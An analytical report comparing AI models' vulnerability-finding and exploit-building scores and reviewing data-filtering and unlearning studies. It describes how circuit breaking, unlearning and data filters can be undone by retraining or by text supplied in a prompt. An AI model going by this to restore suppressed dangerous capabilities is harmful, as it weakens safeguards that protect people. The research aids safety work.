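| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
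| Firefox 147, at least partial success in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 | 0.97 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 0.59 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 0.75 |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but builds between 31 and 75 percent as many exploits. In the Firefox test, the difference appears after a model gains control of a register. Of the attempts that got at least that far, Opus 4.8 finished 13 percent, Opus 5 finished 60 percent and Mythos 5 finished 98 percent. The model receives the crashes at the start of this test, so a partial score is better understood as the first stage of exploitation, although Anthropic treats it as a sign of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

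Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may tie in discovery because both have reached the test's ceiling. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored on 78.7 percent. All four models fall within about three points of each other, although they differ in strength. Perhaps no model can reach the remaining fifth of the targets under the test's conditions. A harder test of discovery might separate Opus 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its newer system cards because the best models score too close to the maximum.

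The smallest ratio is also based on small counts. Even Mythos 5 built a complete exploit for fewer than 2 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets. If the two models were equally good at building these exploits, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox difference, 131 to 221, is much too large to be due to chance.

Opus 4.8 has two discovery scores because Anthropic's system cards contradict each other. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 list it as succeeding on 38.5 percent of the targets and failing on 61.5 percent, while the cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 reverse the two figures. The higher success rate seems more likely. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 54.5 percent of the targets but is well behind Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's other cyber tests, so a large lead for Sonnet 5 on this one would be odd. If 61.5 percent is right, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to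 Opus 5 was 18 percentage points rather than 41.

### Whether cyber training explains the gap

It is tempting to conclude that Mythos 5 builds more exploits because Anthropic trained it on cyber tasks. But the gap between the two models combines several effects:

Mythos 5's score − Opus 5's score = effect of cyber training + effect of size + effect of all other differences

Only the first term is uplift from a data source, and it is zero if Mythos 5 had no more cyber training than Opus 5. Anthropic hasn't made clear whether it did. The Mythos 5 system card describes the training data in nearly the same general words as for Opus 5, and its account of the model's cyber skills doesn't mention whether Anthropic trained the model on cyber tasks. The announcement of Opus 5 mentions the avoided training and the weaker exploitation in the same passage, which suggests a causal link, but Anthropic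 doesn't claim one there. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi writes that the avoided training is part of the reason Opus 5 can't string exploits together the way Mythos 5 can.

Anthropic, however, attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvement rather than to explicit training for them. Mythos Preview came close to Mythos 5 on most of these tests, with 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz to Mythos 5's 13. On Firefox 147, it built 177 full exploits to Mythos 5's 221. If Mythos Preview's skills emerged without targeted training, most of what Mythos 5 can do may not have needed such training either.

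According to Anthropic, neither Opus 5 nor Mythos Preview received targeted cyber training. The two models are about equal on some measures. Opus 5 succeeded on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets, and with reminders it averaged 10.14 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. In Firefox, Opus 5 had at least partial success 218 times and Mythos Preview 217 times. But Mythos Preview turned 177 of those attempts into full exploits, compared with 131 for Opus 5, and on OSS-Fuzz it built 12 complete exploits to Opus 5's four. If Anthropic's statements about both models are accurate, models can differ considerably in exploitation ability without differing in targeted training.

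The two statements may describe different policies, however. Mythos Preview's training could have included many hacking exercises within a general collection of programming tasks, even if Anthropic didn't set out to train it for security. If so, Mythos Preview would have had more cyber practice than Opus 5, for which Anthropic says it avoided such exercises. Anthropic's system cards don't report how many security exercises each model attempted, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

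Model size is the obvious alternative explanation, though the sizes of these models aren't public. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 is plausibly larger than Opus 5. Price is a poor measure of size, however, because companies also set prices for commercial reasons. thezvi also considers a size difference possible, and thinks most tasks don't require a model as big as Mythos.

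General coding ability doesn't explain the gap very well, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are roughly equal at it. On one of Anthropic's research tasks, Opus 5 made a piece of code run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. On a task that involves building a compiler, Opus 5 passed 80.9 percent of the harder tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3 percent. These tasks don't measure whatever helps Mythos 5 finish exploits. It could be practice on exploits, or an ability to carry out a long, fragile chain of steps, which larger models might have more of.

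The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is more informative because it holds more constant. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both models, and it charges the same price for them, so they may be of similar size. Yet full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox 147. If Anthropic's account is right, something other than targeted cyber training must have caused most of that increase. The company credits general improvement, and Opus 5's largest gains were in agentic programming, computer use and long professional tasks. All of these involve trying something, checking the result and trying again, which is also how an agent develops an exploit.

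Some of the increase on Firefox 147 might be due to Opus 5 having seen the fixes for the flaws in this test. Its training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed them, so it may have included those fixes. The model would still have had to build the exploits, and a public fix is only a starting point for that.

The pattern continues with Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic reports 17 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, 245 full exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox 147, and 222 in 410 on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 achieved 132. Its discovery score didn't rise, so exploitation can apparently keep improving after discovery has levelled off on the same test. But Anthropic again describes the training data only in general terms.

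These comparisons are fairly good evidence that a model can become strong at exploitation without targeted cyber training, but much weaker evidence on whether such training would add anything. Opus 5 might have matched Mythos 5 if Anthropic had included cyber tasks, or it might have improved only a little. The large gain from security training in *CyberFactory* makes some improvement likely, but the base model in that paper was much weaker than Opus 5.

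### Attacks on simulated networks

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly disappeared when the UK's AISI had early versions of both models attack its simulated networks. Anthropic reprints AISI's findings on Opus 5 in the system card. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 had completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

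AISI also used a newer network called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, old and insecure protocols are disabled, and the machines sign their traffic so that an attacker can't alter it in transit. No tested model has finished it. Opus 5 got furthest, to step 22 of 23, one step beyond the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average than either. On Cooling Tower, the network with industrial equipment, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished it. AISI judges the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they have access.

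This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because the two sets of tests require different skills. AISI builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker has to find a planted path and follow it through many machines, which takes planning and patience but probably few new exploits of the kind Firefox 147 requires. If cyber training mainly helps with building exploits, a model without it could match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks and still do worse on Anthropic's tests. A difference in size between the models would produce the same pattern if size mattered only for the hardest steps.

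Another test of multi-step attacks did show a gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built from its analysis of real incidents, includes monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees, some more careful than others. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so models can't have trained on them. On the nine that Anthropic used, Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, Opus 5 33.7 percent, Opus 4.8 24.4 percent and Sonnet 5 3.3 percent. So Opus 5's weakness extends beyond low-level exploits. But with only nine scenarios, one or two that suited Mythos 5 could account for most of its lead.

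### Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5

Anthropic has said that it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, which goes further than leaving cyber tasks out. The clearest test of that effort would be to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the effort, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published results for such a copy. The next best comparison is with the neighbouring models.

Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on *ExploitGym*, but it often stopped early, so the lower score may not reflect a successful reduction in capability. A model that stops early can score badly without having lost any knowledge, and its skill may return when a user insists that it continue. ExploitBench offers a partial check because it can remind a model to continue. The reminders raised Opus 4.7's average only from 3.46 to 3.66 of the 16 capabilities, so stopping early wasn't the main problem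 on that test.

The next model was somewhat stronger, as Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 show. Mythos Preview had no special reduction and is included for scale.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench with reminders, average capabilities out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
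| Firefox 147, full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.7 reproduced 88 percent as many flaws from descriptions as Mythos Preview but built fewer than 2 percent as many Firefox exploits. The attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills may not explain this gap. Opus 4.8 shows nearly the same imbalance, and Anthropic describes its training only as avoiding cyber tasks. Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, reproduced 65.2 percent of the CyberGym flaws and built no Firefox exploits. Exploitation seems to be the last of these skills to develop, so any model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview would probably have a similar profile, with or without an attempt to reduce its skills. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 had better top scores than Opus 4.8, reaching 0.8 on three targets while Opus 4.8 never got above 0.6.

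Sonnet 5's results fit poorly with the idea that cyber skill simply follows general ability. It improved on Sonnet 4.6 on three of the four cyber tests that Anthropic reports. It succeeded on 54.5 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 31.6 percent, and did slightly better on ExploitBench and Firefox 147. But its CyberGym score fell from 65.2 to 52.7 percent, a drop too large to be chance on a test of 1,507 tasks.

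Anthropic reports Sonnet 5's decline on CyberGym but doesn't explain it. Sonnet 5 crashed the program in any way in 65.4 percent of the tasks, down from 79.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6, so the decline wasn't just a matter of triggering the wrong flaw more often. One explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on some tasks like CyberGym's that Anthropic later left out. Without them, a model could get worse at reproducing a flaw from a description while improving at everything else. Changes unrelated to the training data, such as a tendency to stop sooner, could have had the same effect.

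### A model trained to find vulnerabilities

By contrast, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify software vulnerabilities. If such training matters a great deal, GPT-5.3-Codex should be clearly better at security than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the two on several tests, some of which Irregular ran.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
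|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web software | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks, scenarios solved | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, attacks on networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models scored equally on OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. Almost all the gains were in attacks on networks, and the category closest to what OpenAI says it trained for did not improve. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model from the same generation as GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 80 percent on Irregular's vulnerability research tests, higher than either of the two models.

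That result is surprising if the training was extensive, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting its effect. GPT-5.2-Codex was already near the top of CVE-Bench. OpenAI also ran that test without giving the model the software's source code, so a model that had learned to find flaws by reading code couldn't use that skill. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the older models in its own scaffold, which could shift the results by a few percentage points in either direction. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much vulnerability training GPT-5.3-Codex had or whether that training used source code or binaries.

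The result from one of OpenAI's network scenarios is more favourable to the training. The model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the binary, work out how it operates and then exploit the server. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex identified the vulnerability and exploited it without them. In another scenario, it identified and exploited a vulnerability by probing a service directly, although OpenAI had designed the task for a model that could look the flaw up online.

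The other new successes seem to depend more on persistence. In one, the model had to control a distant machine over connections that kept failing, and OpenAI describes the attack as fairly simple but hard to carry out. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so the rise from 8 to 12 could overstate how much more reliable the model became.

General coding skill probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement at network attacks. The model performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's test of changes to a large internal codebase, and slightly worse at diagnosing problems from OpenAI's own research. Security training may well have contributed to the improvement, but the model may equally have become better at long tasks with many tools, which neither test measures particularly well.

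OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex vulnerability training and treats it as its first model with High cyber capability. The company applied that label as a precaution and writes that it has no definitive evidence the model reaches that level, so the label doesn't establish that the training made a large difference. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges that Irregular gave it. A few months later, Opus 5 solved a third of the ones that Anthropic gave it, without targeted cyber training.

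## Experiments that remove data or suppress knowledge

Developers' models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one kind of data. Removal experiments come closer to the ideal comparison, in which researchers replace one category of text with neutral text and change nothing else. If the model trained without that category (the filtered model) does worse on some skill, the removed text probably contributed to that skill.

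The researchers also have to test all the abilities they meant to keep, especially in neighbouring subjects, because a decline across all of science wouldn't show that the filter had removed weapons knowledge specifically. Then they try to restore the skill by training the filtered model on the missing subject. If a few examples are enough, the model had probably already learned most of the skill but wasn't showing it, whereas if it needs a great deal of material, it probably never had the skill.

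Retraining is an even more important check on unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Many unlearning methods only hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back.

No published experiment seems to have done all of this for hacking. The best ones removed material on biology or medicine, and only one included security material, which was research papers.

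### Filtering out biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on complete corpora and others on corpora without text related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical vocabulary list, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a less strict version used a small classifier to keep documents that were harmless despite their vocabulary.

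O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote as a relatively safe stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent by chance, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

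The filtered models also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. It quickly stopped working when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles can't have taught the model much about bioweapons, so the knowledge must still have been there. Training on the same articles made no difference to the filtered models.

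Anthropic found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model showed no significant drop on general knowledge, prose or code. Removing text about weapons was unlikely to make a model worse at programming, so the code result is weak evidence of what a cyber filter would do.

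Chen and colleagues don't give the share of the corpus they removed, and they didn't test retraining. Their unfiltered model also had little knowledge to begin with, which limited how far its score could fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their best classifier at sorting harmful from harmless text in a test on documents it had generated itself. But when they used it as a second check on real documents, the filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge. A classifier's score on artificial examples may not predict how well it filters a real corpus.

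Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This approach can, for example, drop the medical words from a town history that mentions an epidemic and keep the rest. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to hold much knowledge about weapons, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and tried to keep knowledge of biology.

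Their main measure uses loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They took the filtered model's loss on medical articles and worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

At the largest size, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token filtering and about 30 for document filtering. An unfiltered model would have matched the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a moderate difference in loss produces a very large slowdown. But the filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and filtering did not noticeably harm performance on the other subjects tested. The slowdown grew with model size, which is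 promising for filtering if the trend holds for much larger models.

Token filtering would probably be harder to apply to code, because a program may not work with a line missing, whereas a sentence usually still makes sense without a medical term. The same line can also be safe in one program and a vulnerability in another, depending on what the rest of the program does.

### How much retraining undoes a filter

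In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20 percent of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. Afterwards they measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

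The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much the loss on the correct answers to test questions increased compared with an unfiltered model, so lower is better. The researchers applied RMU, a common unlearning method, to the filtered model after training.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Added loss, biology | Added loss, general subjects |
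|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 0.59 | 0.16 |

In the largest model, DETER needed more than 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, with a moderate loss in biology. In the next smaller model, with 521 million parameters, it needed 13.5 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model, which may explain part of the difference.

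In the first row, a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after a hundred thousand tokens of retraining, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. Most of this gap is probably due to what the two studies measure. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their style and common vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can answer specialised questions, which requires learning particular facts. The models in *DETER* are also smaller and were trained on far less text, so even the unfiltered one had less medical knowledge to match. A claim that a filter "resists retraining" therefore means little unless it specifies how recovery was tested.

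Even retraining on 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run many more, and they expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data. They note that making the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000. Good data seems easier to get in cybersecurity, where plenty of technical writing is public and a computer can check whether an attempt worked. CTF-Dojo, a hacking-exercise project, got large gains from only 486 recorded sessions, although its models had not been trained on filtered data.

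### Removing security papers and a programming language

The one experiment that removed cyber material also removed some code. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) chose four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's specialised code. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Some filtered models were trained on none of the four subjects and others on just one.

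Training a separate model for every combination takes a lot of compute, so the team also developed GRAM, a method that needs less. It gives a single model a small detachable module for each subject and steers most of what the model learns about that subject into the module. With a module switched off, the model approximates one that never trained on that subject. GRAM came close to matching data filtering in most of the tests.

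Roland and colleagues compared subjects using a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the filtered model predicts text on a subject as well as the unfiltered model did 60 percent of the way through training. The effect of filtering grew with scale, as in Rathi and Radford's work. In the experiment on scale, filtering removed three subjects but kept virology, and larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects while retaining the rest.

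This is the closest existing experiment to a cyber version of *Deep Ignorance*, but it is still quite far from one. The removed cyber data was 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, or 0.25% of the corpus. About 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages stayed in, as did 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, which nobody had searched for security articles. The main results are averages over the removed subjects, so a large effect on nuclear physics could hide a small one on security. They also can't show how much Lisp the filtered models learned from other languages.

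Also, not all of the cyber papers are about breaking into computers. To illustrate the cyber results, the team chose a sentence that defines the success rate of attacks that trick machine-learning models into misclassifying inputs. Without the cyber papers, models were worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". A model could get much worse at this without losing any ability to find a memory error in a C program.

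Roland and colleagues had a practical reason to measure prediction instead of hacking. Models this small, with no training as agents, would presumably fail at almost any realistic exploit with or without the papers in their training data. If both versions score zero, comparing them can't show whether the papers had an effect. The same problem would affect a cyber version of any other experiment in this section. To learn whether some data produces exploitation skill, researchers need an unfiltered model that has the skill, which so far has meant a large, expensive one.

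The team repeated the experiment with 400-million-parameter models after hiding the labels on half of the training data, so that the filter missed half of what it should have removed. The filtered models still reached an average ratio of 0.85 on the four subjects, so most of the knowledge evidently survives if half the text does. GRAM did better, with a ratio of 0.60, perhaps because unlabelled text on a subject still tends to train that subject's module. A real cyber filter would probably also miss a lot, because security knowledge is spread over articles, bug reports, code comments and forum posts, and no published audit has counted even the exploits in a code corpus.

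### Unlearning on WMDP's cyber questions

Unlearning takes much less compute than training a model twice, so more researchers have tried it on cyber knowledge. The WMDP benchmark has 1,987 four-choice cyber questions and comes with a "forget" collection of about 1,000 security documents. Many tests start from Zephyr-7B, an older open model that gets about 44 percent of the questions right.

Unlearning works well if judged by test scores alone. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that an existing method lowered Zephyr's cyber score to 28.9 percent, and that an addition to the method's training objective lowered it further to 26.0, almost chance. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the model's internal signals as it runs, without changing the weights. This cut the cyber score from 43.1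 to 26.5 percent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.9 to 58.1.

A score near 25 percent may actually be too low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 of the cyber questions, in which the researchers judged that 20 tested ordinary computing knowledge, such as the command that changes a file's permissions. Suppose unlearning removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else. The model would guess on 108 questions and answer the other 20 as before. If it knew all 20, its score would be

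(0.25 × 108 + 20) / 128 ≈ 37 percent

If it got only 44 percent of the 20 right, the same as Zephyr's overall score, the result would be 28 percent. The methods that brought Zephyr to about 26 percent have therefore probably suppressed some harmless knowledge as well. The estimate is rough because it rests on a small sample and the researchers' opinion of what is dangerous.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, found a deeper problem with these questions. Unlearning relies on the model having learned the answers from texts like those in the forget collection. A keyword from the correct answer appears somewhere in the collection for 46 percent of the cyber questions, compared with 93 percent in biology. Hu and colleagues closely checked five of these cyber matches and found only one that was relevant to the question. In one of the others, "address" meant a network address in the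 collection but a return address in memory in the question. They estimate that the collection teaches the answers to 10 to 15 percent of the questions. If one in five matches is relevant, the figure is closer to 9 percent, and five examples are far too few for a precise estimate, but the overlap does look small.

Another question asks for the output of a short C program that scrambles some numbers and adds them up. Answering it requires no reading about hacking. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cyber questions mostly measure general ability in the field rather than memory of particular documents. Their own method, which targets only the information in the documents, lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points, and more aggressive settings made MMLU scores collapse. They argue that methods such as RMU achieve larger drops because those methods disrupt the model's reasoning about the whole field,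 including questions that the documents never covered.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also found RMU less effective on the cyber questions, but suggests a simpler explanation, that the cyber collection may be too small. Both explanations could be true. A larger collection would help RMU remove facts that its documents contain, but it is hard to see how it would remove the ability to follow a C program without also making the model worse at C.

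How much these methods reduce programming ability is largely unknown. Researchers usually report side effects as scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, few of which involve code. A drop of less than one point on MMLU therefore doesn't rule out a serious loss of programming ability. There seem to be no published figures on how unlearning on the cyber questions affects a model's ability to write or debug programs.

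### Whether cyber skill can be separated from programming

The best argument that offensive capability can be separated from general coding ability is that attackers need facts that ordinary programmers rarely use, such as how particular defences work, where their gaps are and how to operate certain tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Some security knowledge fits their description of filterable knowledge quite well. In the *ExploitGym* tests, for instance, agents escaped a browser's sandbox with methods that specialists had published. A model that had never read those publications would have had to invent the methods or look them up.

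The gap between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also suggests that exploitation is not quite the same skill as coding. But the cause of that gap may not be a kind of text that a filter could remove.

The argument against separating cyber skill from coding skill is that both rely on the same procedure. To find a vulnerability or debug a program, an agent reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it might go wrong, runs it, examines the result and tries again. A developer can't filter this procedure out as a category of training data, because every bug report and repair exercise teaches some of it, and a model that lacked it would be a poor programmer. After Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, the model could still reproduce most known flaws from a description.

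Keywords that identify attack material can also match harmless code. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) wanted a model to refuse hazardous questions but still answer harmless ones on the same subject, so they needed to recognise hazardous sentences in security texts automatically. Their keywords for practical attack material include the names of attack tools, but also ordinary processor instructions and `printf`, the standard C function for printing text. They used these keywords only to calibrate a score on security texts. A developer who filtered a whole pretraining corpus with similar keywords would remove a large amount of harmless low-level code.

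Lee and colleagues also had to add extra harmless security text to the training data, which they hadn't needed to do for biology. Without it, the model tended to refuse ordinary security questions. They attribute this to benign knowledge being closer to hazardous knowledge in security than in biology. This result comes from one team using one method, but it agrees with what Hu and colleagues found in the WMDP questions.

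They also argue more generally against removal, on the grounds that a model has to know hazardous material to recognise what it should refuse. In their biology experiments, models that knew more of the hazardous answers did refuse more selectively, although the correlation was moderate (0.54). Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Both results may be right, because refusing everything medical is easier than picking out the dangerous questions within a subject, which looks closer to what cybersecurity requires.

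A prompt can also supply the facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone with the right paper's abstract. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. This weakness would probably matter more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a hacking agent normally works with source code, manuals and a debugger, and often with web access, so it can look up many of the removed facts.

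However, having the relevant text isn't always enough to carry out an attack. The abstracts contained the answers, but an exploit takes many steps that no document describes for the specific program. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 received the same public vulnerability descriptions as GPT-4 but exploited none of the vulnerabilities. It presumably lacked the ability to act on what it read, and a stronger general model is more likely to have that ability regardless of what a filter removes.

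On this evidence, filtering training data could probably keep a model from knowing specialised attack techniques, provided it has no way to look them up. Filtering would reduce a model's ability to find flaws much less, because that skill is so similar to ordinary debugging. The effect on exploit building would fall somewhere between these two, but the models in the published experiments were too weak to show where.

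## Data governance: what could be restricted, and at what cost

Restricting training data is worthwhile only if the data contributes to offensive skill and attackers can't easily replace it. Little of the data discussed so far clearly meets both conditions. Defenders use most of the same material, so any restriction would also hinder them somewhat.

### Corpus filters and leaked software

Developers and the makers of open collections such as The Stack can each filter their own corpora. Filtering works best for removing knowledge of specialised attack techniques.

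Defenders would lose some of that knowledge as well. A model trained without material on an attack technique would probably be worse at recognising it in a company's logs, or at explaining why a patch doesn't stop it. If the filter also removed ordinary low-level C code, the model would be less useful to programmers in general.

The filtered texts would be easy to replace, because they would still be public and a filter could miss paraphrases of them. Filtering is still useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because its effect lasts after the download until somebody retrains the model on the missing material.

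Leaked software is the easiest category to give up. Defenders have little legitimate use for another company's stolen source code, and excluding it would barely shrink a corpus. The benefit is probably small too, and mostly limited to the products that leaked. Licence filters can miss copied files, but the software's owner could give dataset makers digital fingerprints of its files to search for. Exact fingerprints would miss edited copies.

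### Exploit code on public platforms

Code hosts could keep exploits out of many corpora at once, but GitHub, the largest, has chosen not to. In March 2021 it removed an exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server while attackers were using them. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub, and in June GitHub published a policy that explicitly allows exploits and malware posted for research.

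GitHub's policy forbids using the platform to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular exploit, usually by putting it behind a login. A login would also keep out most crawlers that collect training data, but the policy is about attacks in progress and doesn't address training.

If platforms banned exploits, defenders would lose a shared source they use to test fixes and write rules that detect attacks. Attackers could often write their own exploits, as Mythos Preview did for some recent Windows flaws, working from the patch and Microsoft's short advisory. A vendor can't withhold the patch, and it can't cut much from the advisory without leaving customers unsure what to fix.

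Delaying publication of an exploit protects more against models that search the web than against models that learn the exploit in training. Suppose a researcher waits 90 days before posting an exploit. A model that starts training a year later can learn from it with or without the delay. A model with web search could read it the day it appears, but by then many organisations will have installed the fix.

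### The dispute over publishing offensive research

Some security researchers are reconsidering whether to publish. Patrick Fussell, who leads the team at IBM that simulates attacks on clients, sets out the reasoning in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. He points out that every public blog post, code repository and conference recording can end up in a model's training data. Six years ago, somebody who read about a new technique had to set up a lab, fix what went wrong and build experience before they could use it. That work gave defenders time to respond, and Fussell thinks models are shortening that time.

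He expects the most advanced work to move into invite-only forums while introductory material stays public. He sees early signs of this move in conference talks that describe a technique without releasing all of the code. He acknowledges that the field would be harder for newcomers to enter and that vendors who rely on public research to build detections would have to pay for private partnerships. In return, he expects important techniques to stay effective for longer and defenders in trusted groups to get better information sooner.

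Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The case for openness comes from an older dispute over attack tools, which Fussell also summarises. Supporters of openness argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers, that secrecy is no substitute for security, and that capable attackers will work out the techniques anyway, often without telling anyone. Fussell used to take a middle position. He thought sharing among professionals was usually worth the harm if they were careful about how prominently they published, but he now doubts that this balance will last.

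One argument for publishing security research is that capable attackers may not need it. AI weakens this argument because less capable attackers might get a lot from a model trained on that research. But AI also makes secrecy less useful, since hiding the details of a flaw may no longer delay attackers by much. In Heelan's tests, agents built exploits for an unpublished flaw by reading source code and debugging.

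Nobody has measured how much models still learn from new articles once they have had plenty of practice, and the case for withholding such articles depends on this. Fussell's essay gives no evidence that any particular publication made a model more dangerous. Most exploits reuse known methods, and another example of one probably teaches a model very little. A researcher who has found a new way around a common defence has a better reason to hesitate before publishing, because there may be no other public account of it.

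The gains Fussell describes are also, in some respects, less clear than the drawbacks. A technique that stays effective for longer helps professional testers, but it equally helps any criminal who has discovered it independently. Companies outside the trusted groups would be the last to learn how to detect it.

### Exercises and records of successful attacks

There is stronger evidence that training on security exercises and records of successful attacks improves offensive capability than there is for articles. *CyberFactory* and CTF-Dojo both showed large gains from this kind of material. Access to it is easier to control because relatively few organisations hold good collections. These organisations include AI developers, testing companies and some university groups, and any of them could limit sharing to people they have vetted.

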